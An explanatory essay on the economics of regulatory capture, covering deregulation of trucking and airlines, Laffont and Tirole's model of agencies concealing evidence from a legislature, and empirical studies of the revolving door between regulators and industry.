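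The airlines are easier to explain away than trucking. Jordan found that they had spent much of the benefit of high fares on half-empty planes, so perhaps they had less to defend than it seemed. In an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2021), Peltzman describes truckers and their unionized workers as the main beneficiaries of freight regulation. In 1970–71 he served on a White House committee that considered reforming it. The truckers and the Teamsters union lobbied hard against any change, while the railroads and shippers did little to support it. The Republican leader in the House then told the committee that nearly every member had truckers and a union local in his district, and he had the project cancelled.

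That leader, Gerald Ford, made deregulation a priority as president in 1975, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's old list.

Peltzman attributes the reversal to changed circumstances. Inflation had made it politically valuable to point to a major industry with falling prices. The government had also taken over a bankrupt railroad and was paying billions of dollars to cover its losses. In the pricing example, these changes correspond to a higher *w*. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit any policy that turns in consumers' favour. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction that hard times would favour producers.

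Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, thinks that the older view of regulation deserves another chance. He proposes that Congress and the agencies do try to promote the general welfare, that private interests sometimes mislead them, and that publicity tends to correct the mistakes. Publicity did play a part in airline deregulation. McDonnell, in *What caused airline deregulation*, summarizes an account by the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk in which congressional hearings exposed the protection of airlines, economists supplied the analysis, and reform-minded appointees took over the Board. But Joskow and colleagues note that economists had published damning studies of trucking in 1959 and of airlines in 1962, more than fifteen years before serious deregulation, so if publicity corrected the mistakes, it did so slowly.

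The trade in political support seems to better explain why these rules lasted so long than why they ended. Even in trucking, deregulation was gradual. The federal reform of 1980 covered traffic between states, and a decade later most states still regulated trucking within their borders much as before. Econlib, an online economics library, lists further federal acts up to 1995, by which time Congress had lifted most of the remaining restrictions, including those the states had imposed.

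### Laws that industry did not want

The laws of Stigler's own time pose a different problem for his theory. The Clean Air Act of 1970 began a five-year run of federal statutes on workplace safety, water quality, consumer products and more. In his contribution to the anniversary collection, Peltzman says that the affected industries resisted these laws, as others had resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era and the labour laws of the New Deal.

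Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. He thought the same theory could explain these burdens, since an industry can lose to groups with more political power. This explanation works well enough when the winner is a rival industry, but less well for clean air, whose beneficiaries are very widely scattered. According to ProMarket, Peltzman himself admits that the theory lacks a role for public-interest advocates such as the Sierra Club.

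The industries' objections appear to have been sincere. A large company might privately welcome a rule that it denounces in public, because new requirements often hurt small firms and newcomers more than established ones. But Carpenter, also writing in Lancieri and colleagues, finds that established drug companies fought the federal drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", though they stood to benefit most from the barriers these laws created. Large firms likewise spent heavily to oppose environmental rules that they could bear more easily than their smaller competitors.

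Carpenter adds that an agency can favour established firms without having traded anything for their support. A drug regulator has more data on companies whose products it has reviewed before, so a careful one may reasonably approve their new drugs with less hesitation. This gives established firms an advantage that looks like the result of a political bargain.

Peltzman now separates the creation of a regulation from its operation. He thinks industries often fight a new agency, but once it exists they learn to deal with it and usually have a large say in what it does. This is a considerable retreat from Stigler's claim that industries acquire their regulation, though it keeps the point that matters most for capture, that industries influence their regulators. It also shifts attention from legislators to agency officials, two groups Stigler barely distinguished. Agency officials do not run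 for election, and they often know things about the firms they regulate that the legislature does not.

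## How an agency is won over by hiding what it knows

An agency that knows more than the legislature can do a company a large favour by keeping quiet. Suppose the staff of a utility commission discover that a power company could run its plants much more cheaply than it claims. If they report this, the legislature will pay the company less. If they instead say that their inquiry was inconclusive, the company keeps the difference, and outsiders will struggle to tell that they lied.

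In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole built a theory of capture in which an agency favours a firm by hiding what it knows from the legislature. They assume that the firm knows its own costs, that the agency sometimes learns them, and that the legislature has to rely on the agency's reports. In Peltzman's model, by contrast, officials trade off the interests of groups whose gains and losses everyone can see.

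### The firm, the agency and Congress

In the working paper behind the article, Laffont and Tirole (1988) start with a monopoly whose cost per unit is *β* − *e*. Here *β* is what a unit would cost if the managers made no effort to economize, and *e* is the amount their effort saves. The managers dislike effort, and *ψ*(*e*) is the money it would take to compensate them for it. Each further bit of effort is harder than the last.

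Congress covers the firm's production costs, keeps the revenue from customers and pays the firm a fee, *t*. The firm's profit is therefore *t* − *ψ*(*e*). Congress can see the final production cost but not how much of it was unavoidable, so it can't tell whether a high cost reflects old equipment or idle managers.

The agency has the time and expertise to investigate. With some probability it learns *β* and obtains evidence it can show Congress, and otherwise it learns nothing. It cannot invent evidence, so it can mislead Congress only by claiming to have found nothing.

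Congress wants the greatest total benefit for everyone, including the firm and the agency. But it raises money through taxes, which discourage useful work and trade, so each dollar raised costs the public 1 + *λ* dollars. Laffont and Tirole put *λ* at roughly 0.3 for the United States. At that rate, a dollar of unnecessary profit costs the public $1.30 and benefits the firm by $1, for a net loss of 30 cents.

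### Why a low-cost firm profits from ignorance

Suppose the firm produces one unit, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Before any effort by the managers, the unit is equally likely to cost 2 or 1.5. An effort of *e* costs the managers *e*²/2.

If Congress knew *β*, it would ask for an effort of 1, because beyond that point the managers would need more than a dollar in compensation for each extra dollar saved. A high-cost firm would bring its cost down from 2 to 1, and a low-cost firm from 1.5 to 0.5. Each would receive a fee of 0.5, which just compensates its managers for their effort, so neither would make a profit.

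If Congress doesn't know *β*, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one. To produce at a cost of 1, it needs an effort of only 0.5, which costs its managers 0.125. It still collects the fee of 0.5 and keeps the remaining 0.375. This is its information rent, the extra profit a firm keeps because its overseer does not know its true costs. In general, the rent is

*Φ*(*e*) = *ψ*(*e*) − *ψ*(*e* − Δ*β*),

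where *e* is the effort that Congress asks of a high-cost firm and Δ*β* is the gap between the two cost levels. In the example, it works out to 0.5*e* − 0.125.

Congress can stop the low-cost firm from pretending to have high costs by letting it earn the same profit honestly. It can also make pretending less profitable by requiring less effort from high-cost firms. Lowering that effort from 1 to 0.885 costs the public about 0.009 in lost efficiency when the firm really is high-cost. When the firm is low-cost, the change reduces its rent from 0.375 to 0.317, which saves the public about 0.017. Since the two types are equally likely, the reduction is worthwhile, and 0.885 is the best level.

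The low-cost firm still makes an effort of 1. Only the high-cost firm's effort falls, because lowering it reduces what a low-cost firm could gain by imitating a high-cost one.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the agency has evidence that the firm is low-cost. If the agency reports this, the firm loses its rent. If the agency claims to have found nothing, the firm keeps a rent of *Φ*(*e*). This rent is the firm's stake in the report and the most it would pay for the agency's silence. A high-cost firm makes no profit whatever the agency reports, so it has no reason to pay the agency.

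The payment can take forms other than cash. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, friendships, contributions to politicians with influence over the agency, and a promise not to criticize the agency in public. Most of these are worth less to an official than they cost the firm. Let *λ*<sub>f</sub> be the extra cost to the firm of giving an official something the official values at a dollar. If *λ*<sub>f</sub> is 0.5, a favour worth $100 to the official costs the firm $150. The extra cost is higher when there is legal risk or when officials take public service seriously.

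Congress can outbid the firm by paying the agency for its evidence. Let *s*\* be the lowest income for which the agency will work, and let *s*<sub>1</sub> be its income when it proves that the firm is low-cost. To buy silence, the firm has to make up the difference, *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*\*, at a cost of 1 + *λ*<sub>f</sub> per dollar. It has no reason to do so if

(1 + *λ*<sub>f</sub>)(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*\*) ≥ *Φ*(*e*).

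A set of rewards that meets this condition is collusion-proof, meaning that the agency gains nothing by hiding information for a group. Congress pays no more than it must, so the two sides of the condition are equal. For any other report, the agency gets only *s*\*.

Congress could have kept the high-cost firm's effort at 0.885 and paid the agency 0.317/1.5, or about 0.212, for its evidence. But reducing that effort now saves money in two ways, because it lowers both the rent of a low-cost firm that the agency fails to identify and the reward for identifying one. Congress therefore asks the high-cost firm for even less effort.

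Let *q* be output, *ν* the chance that the firm is low-cost and *p* the chance that the agency learns the truth. Using primes for rates of change, the best level of effort satisfies

*ψ*′(*e*) = *q* − [*λ*/(1 + *λ*)] × [*ν*/(1 − *ν*)] × *k* × *Φ*′(*e*).

With an honest agency, *k* is 1. When Congress must also prevent collusion,

*k* = 1 + *p*/[(1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*<sub>f</sub>)].

If the agency learns the truth half the time and *λ*<sub>f</sub> is 0.5, *k* is about 1.67. The effort asked of a high-cost firm is then 1 − (0.3/1.3) × 1.67 × 0.5, or 0.808.

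| | Congress knows the firm's costs | Costs hidden, agency honest | Costs hidden, agency open to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort asked of a high-cost firm | 1 | 0.885 | 0.808 |
| Rent of a low-cost firm | 0 | 0.317 | 0.279 |
| Agency's reward for evidence of low costs | none | none | 0.186 |

The efforts and rents in the last two columns apply when the agency reports that it found nothing. If it produces evidence, Congress sets the effort at 1 and leaves the firm no rent.

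### Capture without bribes

In this solution, no money changes hands between the firm and the agency, and the agency always tells the truth. Laffont and Tirole prove that Congress loses nothing by ruling out bribes in this way, because it can pay the agency whatever the firm would have paid. The agency is not captured under Carpenter and Moss's definition, but the possibility of capture has still changed the policy and made the public worse off.

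If the theory is right, a lack of visible collusion is weak evidence that the risk of collusion does little harm, because much of the harm would come from the rules that governments adopt to prevent collusion. In the example, the risk lowers expected welfare by about 0.015, mostly through the distortion of effort and the agency's reward. Before counting the agency's basic pay, expected welfare is still about 0.011 higher with the agency than without it, so the agency is worth having if that pay is low enough.

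Being able to bribe the agency also makes the firm worse off. When the agency finds nothing, a low-cost firm earns 0.279 instead of the 0.317 it would earn if everyone knew the agency was incorruptible. In Stigler's theory, an industry that gains influence over its regulator gets more favours, but here Congress anticipates the influence and reduces what the industry can gain from it.

The main prediction is that the risk of capture leads to weak incentives for firms to cut costs, which economists call low-powered incentives. The extreme case is a cost-plus contract, which reimburses a firm for whatever it spends and adds a fixed profit. The firm then has no reason to cut costs, but it also has no reason to hide how low they could be. Laffont and Tirole offer no data on this prediction, which would be difficult to test because Congress weakens incentives somewhat even when the agency is honest.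 Finding a cost-plus contract would therefore not show that anyone feared collusion.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In the example, weakening incentives further, so that effort falls from 0.885 to 0.808, removes only about 6 percent of the welfare loss that the risk of collusion would otherwise cause, because most of the protection comes from the agency's reward. But if the agency learned the truth three times out of four instead of half the time, the best level of effort would fall to 0.654. A better-informed agency collects its reward more often, so Congress has more reason to keep the reward small. Weak incentives also do less harm, because they now apply only a quarter of the time.

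### Who gains from concealment

Laffont and Tirole examine what happens when several groups can influence the agency. They let output vary and add local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. These residents, whom they call environmentalists, don't buy the product or pay the taxes that support it, so they want the firm to produce less.

The residents can gain from an uninformed Congress too. When Congress knows that a firm is high-cost, it asks the firm for full effort, which holds down the cost of each unit and makes a larger output worthwhile. When Congress doesn't know, it asks for less effort, so each unit costs more, the price is higher, and output and pollution are lower. The residents would therefore like the agency to hide evidence that the firm is high-cost.

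Let *D*(*q*) be the damage from an output of *q*, and *λ*<sub>e</sub> the extra cost to the residents of getting a dollar's worth of benefit to the agency. If *s*<sub>2</sub> is the agency's income for proving that the firm is high-cost, Congress must now also ensure that

(1 + *λ*<sub>e</sub>)(*s*<sub>2</sub> − *s*\*) ≥ *D*(*q*<sub>known</sub>) − *D*(*q*<sub>unknown</sub>).

The right-hand side is the additional damage that the residents suffer when the agency reveals what it knows.

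Congress can reduce this reward by narrowing the gap between the two outputs. It has the firm produce less than it otherwise would when the agency proves that costs are high, and more when the agency reports nothing. But cutting the unit cost saves more when the firm produces more, so Congress also asks for more effort from a high-cost firm when the agency reports nothing. This raises the rent that a low-cost firm can earn by imitating a high-cost one, so a low-cost firm makes more profit when the residents are better organized.

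Laffont and Tirole call the firm and the residents "objective accomplices". Both groups benefit when Congress is ignorant, even if they don't cooperate or want the agency to hide the same evidence. Their pressures can therefore add up, whereas they might cancel out if one group's gain were the other's loss.

The result depends on Congress needing the product even from a high-cost firm. Otherwise, Congress can let the firm operate only at a cost that a high-cost firm could not meet. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by pretending to be high-cost, and its rent disappears. Stronger residents make this option more attractive to Congress, so they could hurt the firm after all.

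Consumers have no power in this model, however large their stakes or however well they organize. They want high output, and Congress chooses a lower output when it is uninformed, so they never want the agency to hide anything. At most they would pay the agency to disclose its evidence, but Congress already rewards it enough to do that. Environmentalists are also powerless when the firm's output is fixed and Congress is paying it to clean up its pollution. They want Congress to be well informed, because that makes the clean-up cheaper and Congress then buys more of it.

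In Laffont and Tirole's theory, an agency with hard evidence can help a group only by concealing it, so a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. This contradicts the idea of an auction in which the group willing to pay the most wins. It also differs from Becker's theory, in which a policy that wastes a lot of money puts its supporters at a disadvantage.

The argument is clever but takes a very narrow view of what agencies do. Real agencies also decide how hard to investigate, how to interpret ambiguous data and which violations to pursue. In the model, the agency's chance of learning the truth is fixed. If the agency had to work to find evidence, consumers might well have a reason to reward it for looking. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that consumers could help by supplying information themselves or checking on the agency. The result shows that wanting to pay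 more is not always enough to win over an agency, but consumer groups may still have influence in practice.

### When the legislature cannot be trusted either

Laffont and Tirole admit that a benevolent Congress is an oversimplification, since interest groups also lobby its members, but they defend the assumption as a first step. They also suggest that the "agency" in the model could stand for an agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for the other members. This interpretation works if interest groups influence only a few well-placed members, but not if a group influences most of the legislature.

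The assumption that officials always act in the public interest also makes it hard to explain why laws restrict what they may do, since such officials could only do worse with fewer options. For example, American agencies that regulate electricity and telephone companies are not allowed to give those companies public money.

In a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions*, Laffont and Tirole (1989) suggest that distrust of regulators might explain this restriction. In their model, the agency always knows the firm's costs but can lie about them freely because it has no hard evidence to present. Consumers can find such evidence by paying for an investigation, and they can take it to court.

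Laffont and Tirole compare two mandates. Under the first, the agency may subsidize the firm. The agency bases the price on marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, and taxpayers cover any fixed costs that the price does not. Under the second, subsidies are illegal, so the price must cover all of the firm's costs. A benevolent agency would do better with the first mandate, because a firm's fixed costs should not affect how much its customers buy.

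But suppose the agency and the firm exaggerate the fixed costs. Under the first mandate, taxpayers bear the loss and the price doesn't change, so consumers have no reason to investigate. Laffont and Tirole assume that taxpayers are too dispersed to respond, so the agency colludes every time. If subsidies are illegal, the exaggeration raises the price, which gives consumers a reason to investigate.

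Consumers won't always investigate, though. If they did, the agency would never lie and they would be wasting their money. If they never investigated, it would always lie. Each side ends up acting unpredictably, and the chance that consumers investigate a claim of high costs is

*y* = *Φ*/[*Φ* + *s*(1 + *λ*<sub>f</sub>)],

where *Φ* is the firm's gain from the lie and *s* is the income that the agency loses if consumers catch it. If the lie is worth $375,000 to the firm, the agency stands to lose $250,000 and *λ*<sub>f</sub> is 0.5, consumers investigate half the time. Paying the agency more gives it more to lose, so consumers can check less often.

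The ban on subsidies is more likely to be worthwhile when consumers can investigate cheaply. If an investigation costs almost nothing, the agency hardly ever lies. If the possible exaggeration is small, the ban does more harm than good, because it distorts prices to prevent a minor loss. Laffont and Tirole also construct a case of what Carpenter and Moss would call strong capture, in which both kinds of regulation are worse than leaving the monopoly alone.

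Laffont and Tirole compare only two possible mandates and do not claim that either is the best available. Other watchdogs, such as auditors and congressional committees, might make the ban unnecessary, but a firm could bribe them as well. Consumer groups have at least one advantage over a paid auditor, because they automatically gain more from exposing a large overcharge than from exposing a small one. Laffont and Tirole leave open whether these groups' representatives are any harder to bribe.

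*Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* considers politicians who may lose the next election. An agency independent of them can make deals with interest groups both before and after the election, so there are more opportunities for collusion and preventing it costs more. However, large bribes are disproportionately hard to deliver, so the agency would rather receive moderate ones whoever wins, which makes policy more stable when power changes hands.

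### When the evidence is not conclusive

The first model also depends on the agency being unable to fabricate evidence. If it could, a reward for proving that a firm is low-cost would encourage it to frame high-cost firms, or to threaten to do so unless they paid. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) suggests guarding against this by letting other experts or a court review findings against a firm. Patent applicants and drug companies already have such rights of appeal in the United States and Europe. A reviewer can catch a false accusation much more easily than missing evidence, because someone has an interest in contesting the accusation.

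Congress may do better to ignore information that nobody can prove. Laffont and Tirole consider a firm with two groups of customers, one cheaper to serve than the other. The firm knows which group is cheaper, and Congress would like to charge that group less. The customers who cost more to serve could pay the firm to lie about which group is which. If the difference in cost is small, Congress does best to charge everyone the same price, so that nobody gains from the lie. The customers who are cheaper to serve then subsidize the others.

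Congress may even want to allow bribes in this situation. If the customers who are cheaper to serve can also pay the firm, they can outbid the others and get it to tell the truth. Congress cannot offer the same reward because, unlike the customers, it cannot tell whether the firm's statement is true. This works only if getting money to the firm costs the customers little more than raising taxes costs the public.

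### Promises that no court will enforce

A firm that promises an official a favour for keeping quiet can break its word afterwards, and the official cannot sue. Laffont and Tirole assume that both sides honour their secret agreements, but which kinds of influence should work depends on why they would do so.

Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, proposes that the agreements last because the agency and the interest group deal with each other repeatedly, so a side that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. On this view, *λ*<sub>f</sub> depends on how patient the parties are, what they know and how the law organizes the agency, not just on the bribes or dinners themselves. Martimort also aims to explain why regulation gets less efficient as an agency ages, an idea that Bernstein had proposed without a formal model.

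Other economists doubt that capture requires an agreement between the regulator and the industry. *A Theory of Soft Capture* argues that the evidence for bribery and revolving doors is scarce and inconclusive, and instead models capture as a result of how information reaches the regulator.

De Chiara and Schwarz keep the agreement but assume that officials are replaced over time while the firm remains. In each period, an expert at the agency examines a new product. If he finds it unsafe, he may be able to hide the evidence, and the firm would like him to.

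A secret bribe doesn't work. Later experts can't see whether the firm paid, so it loses nothing by breaking its promise. The current expert realizes this and reports the truth. If the firm pays in advance, he can take the money and report the truth anyway. But later experts can see a well-paid job, and they will stop cooperating if the firm fails to reward an expert who cooperated. The firm and the experts never have to discuss the arrangement.

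De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate this with a product that earns the firm 20 and causes damage of 30 if it is unsafe. Half of all products are unsafe, and an expert can hide the evidence one time in five, at a cost to himself of 0.5. If the firm values a payoff in the next period at 90 percent of the same payoff today, it can credibly promise a salary up to about 2.8 above what the expert could earn elsewhere. A bonus of about 2.3 for reporting the danger would be enough to prevent capture. If the firm values the next period at less than about 23 percent of the present one, it cannot credibly promise enough to tempt the expert.

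The legislature does not always prevent capture in this model. If raising money for bonuses is costly enough, the legislature may prefer to accept some unsafe products. In the example, this happens once each dollar of public money costs an extra 91 cents or more to raise, assuming the law lets experts join the firm freely.

The law could also ban experts from working in the industry, but the industry would then lose their skills. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a ban that applies only to experts whose reports favoured the firm. An expert who reports a danger can still take a job there, so he has no reason to conceal it. But when firms can influence how safe their products are, a firm that badly wants to hire experts may spend less on safety, because it can hire only those who find something wrong.

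The claim that secret bribes fail is probably too strong for agencies where the same official supervises a firm for many years and can see whether it keeps its promises. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that bribes could work if experts could warn one another about a dishonest firm without loss or risk to themselves. Their argument still explains why a firm might prefer to reward an official openly. A new job is legal, the firm can say it hired him for his expertise, and everyone still at the agency can see how well he is doing.

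## Jobs and careers between regulator and industry

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. De Chiara and Schwarz show how a firm could use it to reward lenient officials, but a firm might equally want to hire the official who was strictest with it.

Such moves are common at the top of American business. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) traces the careers of 420,153 people who held senior corporate positions between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the 12,869 firms in the data had at least one senior employee or director who had once worked for a federal executive agency. Lobbying is a less common destination. *Foot Out the Door* covers more than 15,000 officials of the George W. Bush and Obama administrations and identifies 692 who became lobbyists, about 6.5 percent of those who left.

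### Two ways to earn a job

An official who hopes to work in industry may go easy on the firms that could hire him. Economists call this the quid pro quo or rent-seeking hypothesis. He may instead enforce the rules strictly and well, either to build expertise that employers will pay for or to show them how good he is. This is the human capital hypothesis, known in research on banking as regulatory schooling.

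The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts that an official who later moves to industry will treat his future employer better than other firms while he is still in office, especially when firms are hiring. The human capital hypothesis predicts that he will be tougher or more accurate than colleagues who stay. After he leaves, a firm that hired him for his expertise should get better at something he knows about, such as managing risk. A firm that hired him as a reward has already received its favour, though it may get more from his former colleagues if they hope to be hired too. A firm may also have hired him for his contacts, which should lose value as the people he knows leave office.

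Both hypotheses can be true of the same official, who might be strict with most firms but lenient with the one he wants to join. Strictness does not always serve the public. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) point out in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that officials who profit from their expertise have a reason to favour needlessly complex rules.

### Patent examiners

The best evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Most inventors apply for patents through law firms, and these firms like to hire former examiners. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may pay one with a law degree a starting salary of as much as $160,000. Everything an examiner sends to a law firm has the firm's name and address on the cover page. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions but rarely has time to check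 them properly.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the later careers of the examiners who decided them. Examiners who went on to practise patent law were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant an application if it came from the firm that later hired them, compared with an average grant rate of 63 percent. The lowest estimate comes from comparing each examiner's decisions about that firm with the same examiner's decisions about other firms, and adjusting for some firms' usually higher grant rates.

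This difference could have an innocent explanation, which Tabakovic and Wollmann set out in a simple model:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*.

Here *y* is the protection an examiner grants a firm and *x* is how much he wants to work there. The other two terms are what he believes the firm deserves, and *η* is any part of that belief connected to his wish to join it. Capture means *θ* is greater than zero. But an examiner who admires a firm's work might approve its applications and later seek a job there, which would produce a positive correlation between *x* and *y* even if *θ* were zero.

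He could not have achieved it by picking out the firm's easiest applications, because the Office assigns applications within narrow technical units more or less at random. Tabakovic and Wollmann also ran several tests that admiration for one firm would struggle to pass:

- Examiners were lenient toward firms that might have hired them but didn't. In the most demanding version of the test, they were 5 points more likely to grant applications from other firms in their future employer's ZIP code.
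- The favour to future employers averaged 7.4 points in years when private employment grew slowly and 16 points in years when it grew strongly.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they also tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the Office showed no such preference.

The favoured patents were also worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that examiners had held them to a lower standard. Their claims were broader too. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest independent claim, which narrows it, but examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the applicant was their future employer.

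Overall, however, the patents these examiners granted received roughly 6 to 9 percent more citations than those their colleagues granted. They may have been better than average at the job except when dealing with firms they hoped to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this comparison, but it is a reason to hesitate before driving such people away.

### Securities lawyers and bank regulators

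The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces American securities law, and many of its lawyers leave for private firms that defend companies against it. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 196 were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms and 37 had gone elsewhere.

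SEC lawyers who left for law firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and did not differ from them in how often they referred cases for criminal prosecution or pursued chief executives. Those who joined firms specializing in SEC defence were tougher on all three measures, although lawyers courting future employers might be expected to be more lenient. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile of specialization was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

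These lawyers may have been tough simply because they were the best. deHaan and colleagues respond that the best lawyers should have been tough wherever they went next, but only those who left for specialist firms were. This is only partly convincing, because specialist firms may be the best at spotting talented SEC litigators. Either way, the SEC got good work from lawyers who were about to leave.

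On some measures, however, lawyers bound for specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or if they joined firms that already employed many SEC alumni. Contacts are probably more valuable than usual in both situations.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer who wanted to do a company a favour could do it earlier, by dropping the investigation. deHaan and colleagues had no data on abandoned investigations, so they looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop, and found no sign of leniency. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), was not persuaded that this settled the matter. He told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that POGO had found contacts between current and former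 staff long before any litigation.

In a broader but cruder study, Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 CVs of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking site. They compared job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. Slightly more regulators moved to the private sector when and where enforcement was heavier, although fewer should have done so if banks reward leniency. The increase in people joining the regulators was about six times as large. Both findings fit the idea that people join to learn the rules and then sell that knowledge.

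Lucca and colleagues rightly call this evidence "admittedly naïve", since they could not see how any regulator treated any bank. A bank in trouble with its regulator also has more reason than usual to hire somebody with friends there, so heavy enforcement might increase departures even if banks wanted only contacts.

### What employers get

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) reports that when financial firms announced they had hired a former regulator, their shares rose that day by an average of 0.6 percent relative to their industry. Investors could have been expecting either favours or better management.

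The changes after the hire look more like better management. In the following quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average level. Firms also reduced their debt relative to their assets, partly by paying smaller dividends. Shive and Forster found no such changes when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. They found little evidence of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before or after a hire, but they could see only public enforcement, so they conclude only that any favours were not flagrant. The new executive may not be the only cause of the lower risk, since a firm under pressure from its regulator might hire him as part of a clean-up.

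In Congress, it is easier to separate the value of a lobbyist's contacts from the value of his knowledge. When a senator leaves office, a former aide who has become a lobbyist keeps his knowledge of legislation but loses his contact in the Senate. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found that the revenue such lobbyists generated fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year for the median former aide. They compared each lobbyist's revenue before and after the senator left, using lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 that included 88 such lobbyists.

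The drop was immediate and lasting. Lobbyists lost substantially if their senator had sat on the Finance or Appropriations committee, which have power over taxes and spending, but had no detectable loss if their former employer had sat on no comparably powerful committee. Some of what they lost may have been the value of knowing how their old boss thinks, which stops being useful when the boss retires. But this knowledge is hard to distinguish from a contact.

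Emery and Faccio found that after a firm hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, the firm's yearly chance of winning a government contract was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. Hiring people who had been out of government for longer had no such effect. Emery and Faccio take this as support for what they call the knowledge hypothesis, but they count personal connections as knowledge, so their result does not show whether firms were paying for expertise or connections.

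Firms were also more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts after these hires, and the resulting price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mainly with simpler contracts, where one would expect technical expertise to matter least.

Emery and Faccio also found that firms were 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire. The official may have been doing a favour for a future employer, or the firm may have needed someone to help carry out the work it had just won. Some cases are outright deals. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, pleaded guilty to a corruption felony and was sentenced to nine months in jail in connection with an inflated price for leasing aircraft from Boeing, her future employer.

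### Why the results differ

The patent and SEC studies reach nearly opposite conclusions, but they cover very different jobs. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few outsiders read. An SEC trial lawyer works on public cases with dollar amounts attached, and a weak case reflects badly on the lawyer in the eyes of potential employers.

Employers want different things from the officials they might hire. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its applications. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC is not the target of the case and may even gain from strict enforcement, because worried companies need more lawyers. An official has most reason to be lenient when the firm that benefits might hire him and nobody else is likely to notice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise reports that verdicts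 on the revolving door vary with the agency.

The studies also measure different things. deHaan and colleagues mostly asked whether departing lawyers were tough in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether departing examiners were soft on particular firms. Emery and Faccio describe research by Elisabeth Kempf that examined both questions for 245 analysts at the credit rating agency Moody's. Investment banks were more likely to hire more accurate analysts, but leniency toward a particular bank also improved an analyst's chances of a job there, which a study of average accuracy alone would have missed.

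### Cooling-off periods

Governments usually respond to the revolving door with cooling-off periods, which limit what officials may do for a time after they leave. Former U.S. officials face a lifetime ban on specific matters they personally handled, and senior officials may not contact their former agency on any subject for a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026). Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* adds that officials must withdraw from certain matters while negotiating for a job.

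Most of these rules restrict whom former officials may approach rather than where they may work. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not represent the firm's clients before the SEC for a year. But as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out, he could still advise the firm and its clients behind the scenes. Such a rule temporarily makes former officials' contacts less valuable, but not their expertise. It discourages leniency among officials still in office only indirectly, by making them less attractive to hire.

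Even so, officials seem to care about the restrictions. Some of the federal rules apply only to employees whose base salary exceeds a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below it. Some employees appear to give up a pay rise to avoid the restrictions. This doesn't show that they were lenient, but Emery and Faccio report that Kalmenovitz and his colleagues also found that employees who later moved to the private sector issued fewer and less costly regulations than those who stayed.

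According to the summary in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz and colleagues also estimated that abolishing all the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3 percent and save firms about $340 million a year in compliance costs. They estimated that tightening the restrictions would reduce the supply of labour to the public sector by only 0.14 percent.

This last estimate counts against the usual objection to cooling-off periods, that they deter good recruits. It does not refute it, because an agency could lose its most employable people while its headcount barely changed. Bank regulators already have trouble keeping such people. Lucca and colleagues found that staff with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others, when the median stay was six years. Of those who started in 1988, about 88 percent stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent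 of those who started two decades later.

The most direct evidence that restrictions on moving to industry change regulators' behaviour comes from state insurance commissioners. Between 2000 and 2018, 38 percent of them moved to the insurance industry after their terms. According to Emery and Faccio's summary of Tenekedjieva's research, commissioners who later made this move had been lenient in supervising insurers' finances, and laws restricting such moves led to stricter oversight.

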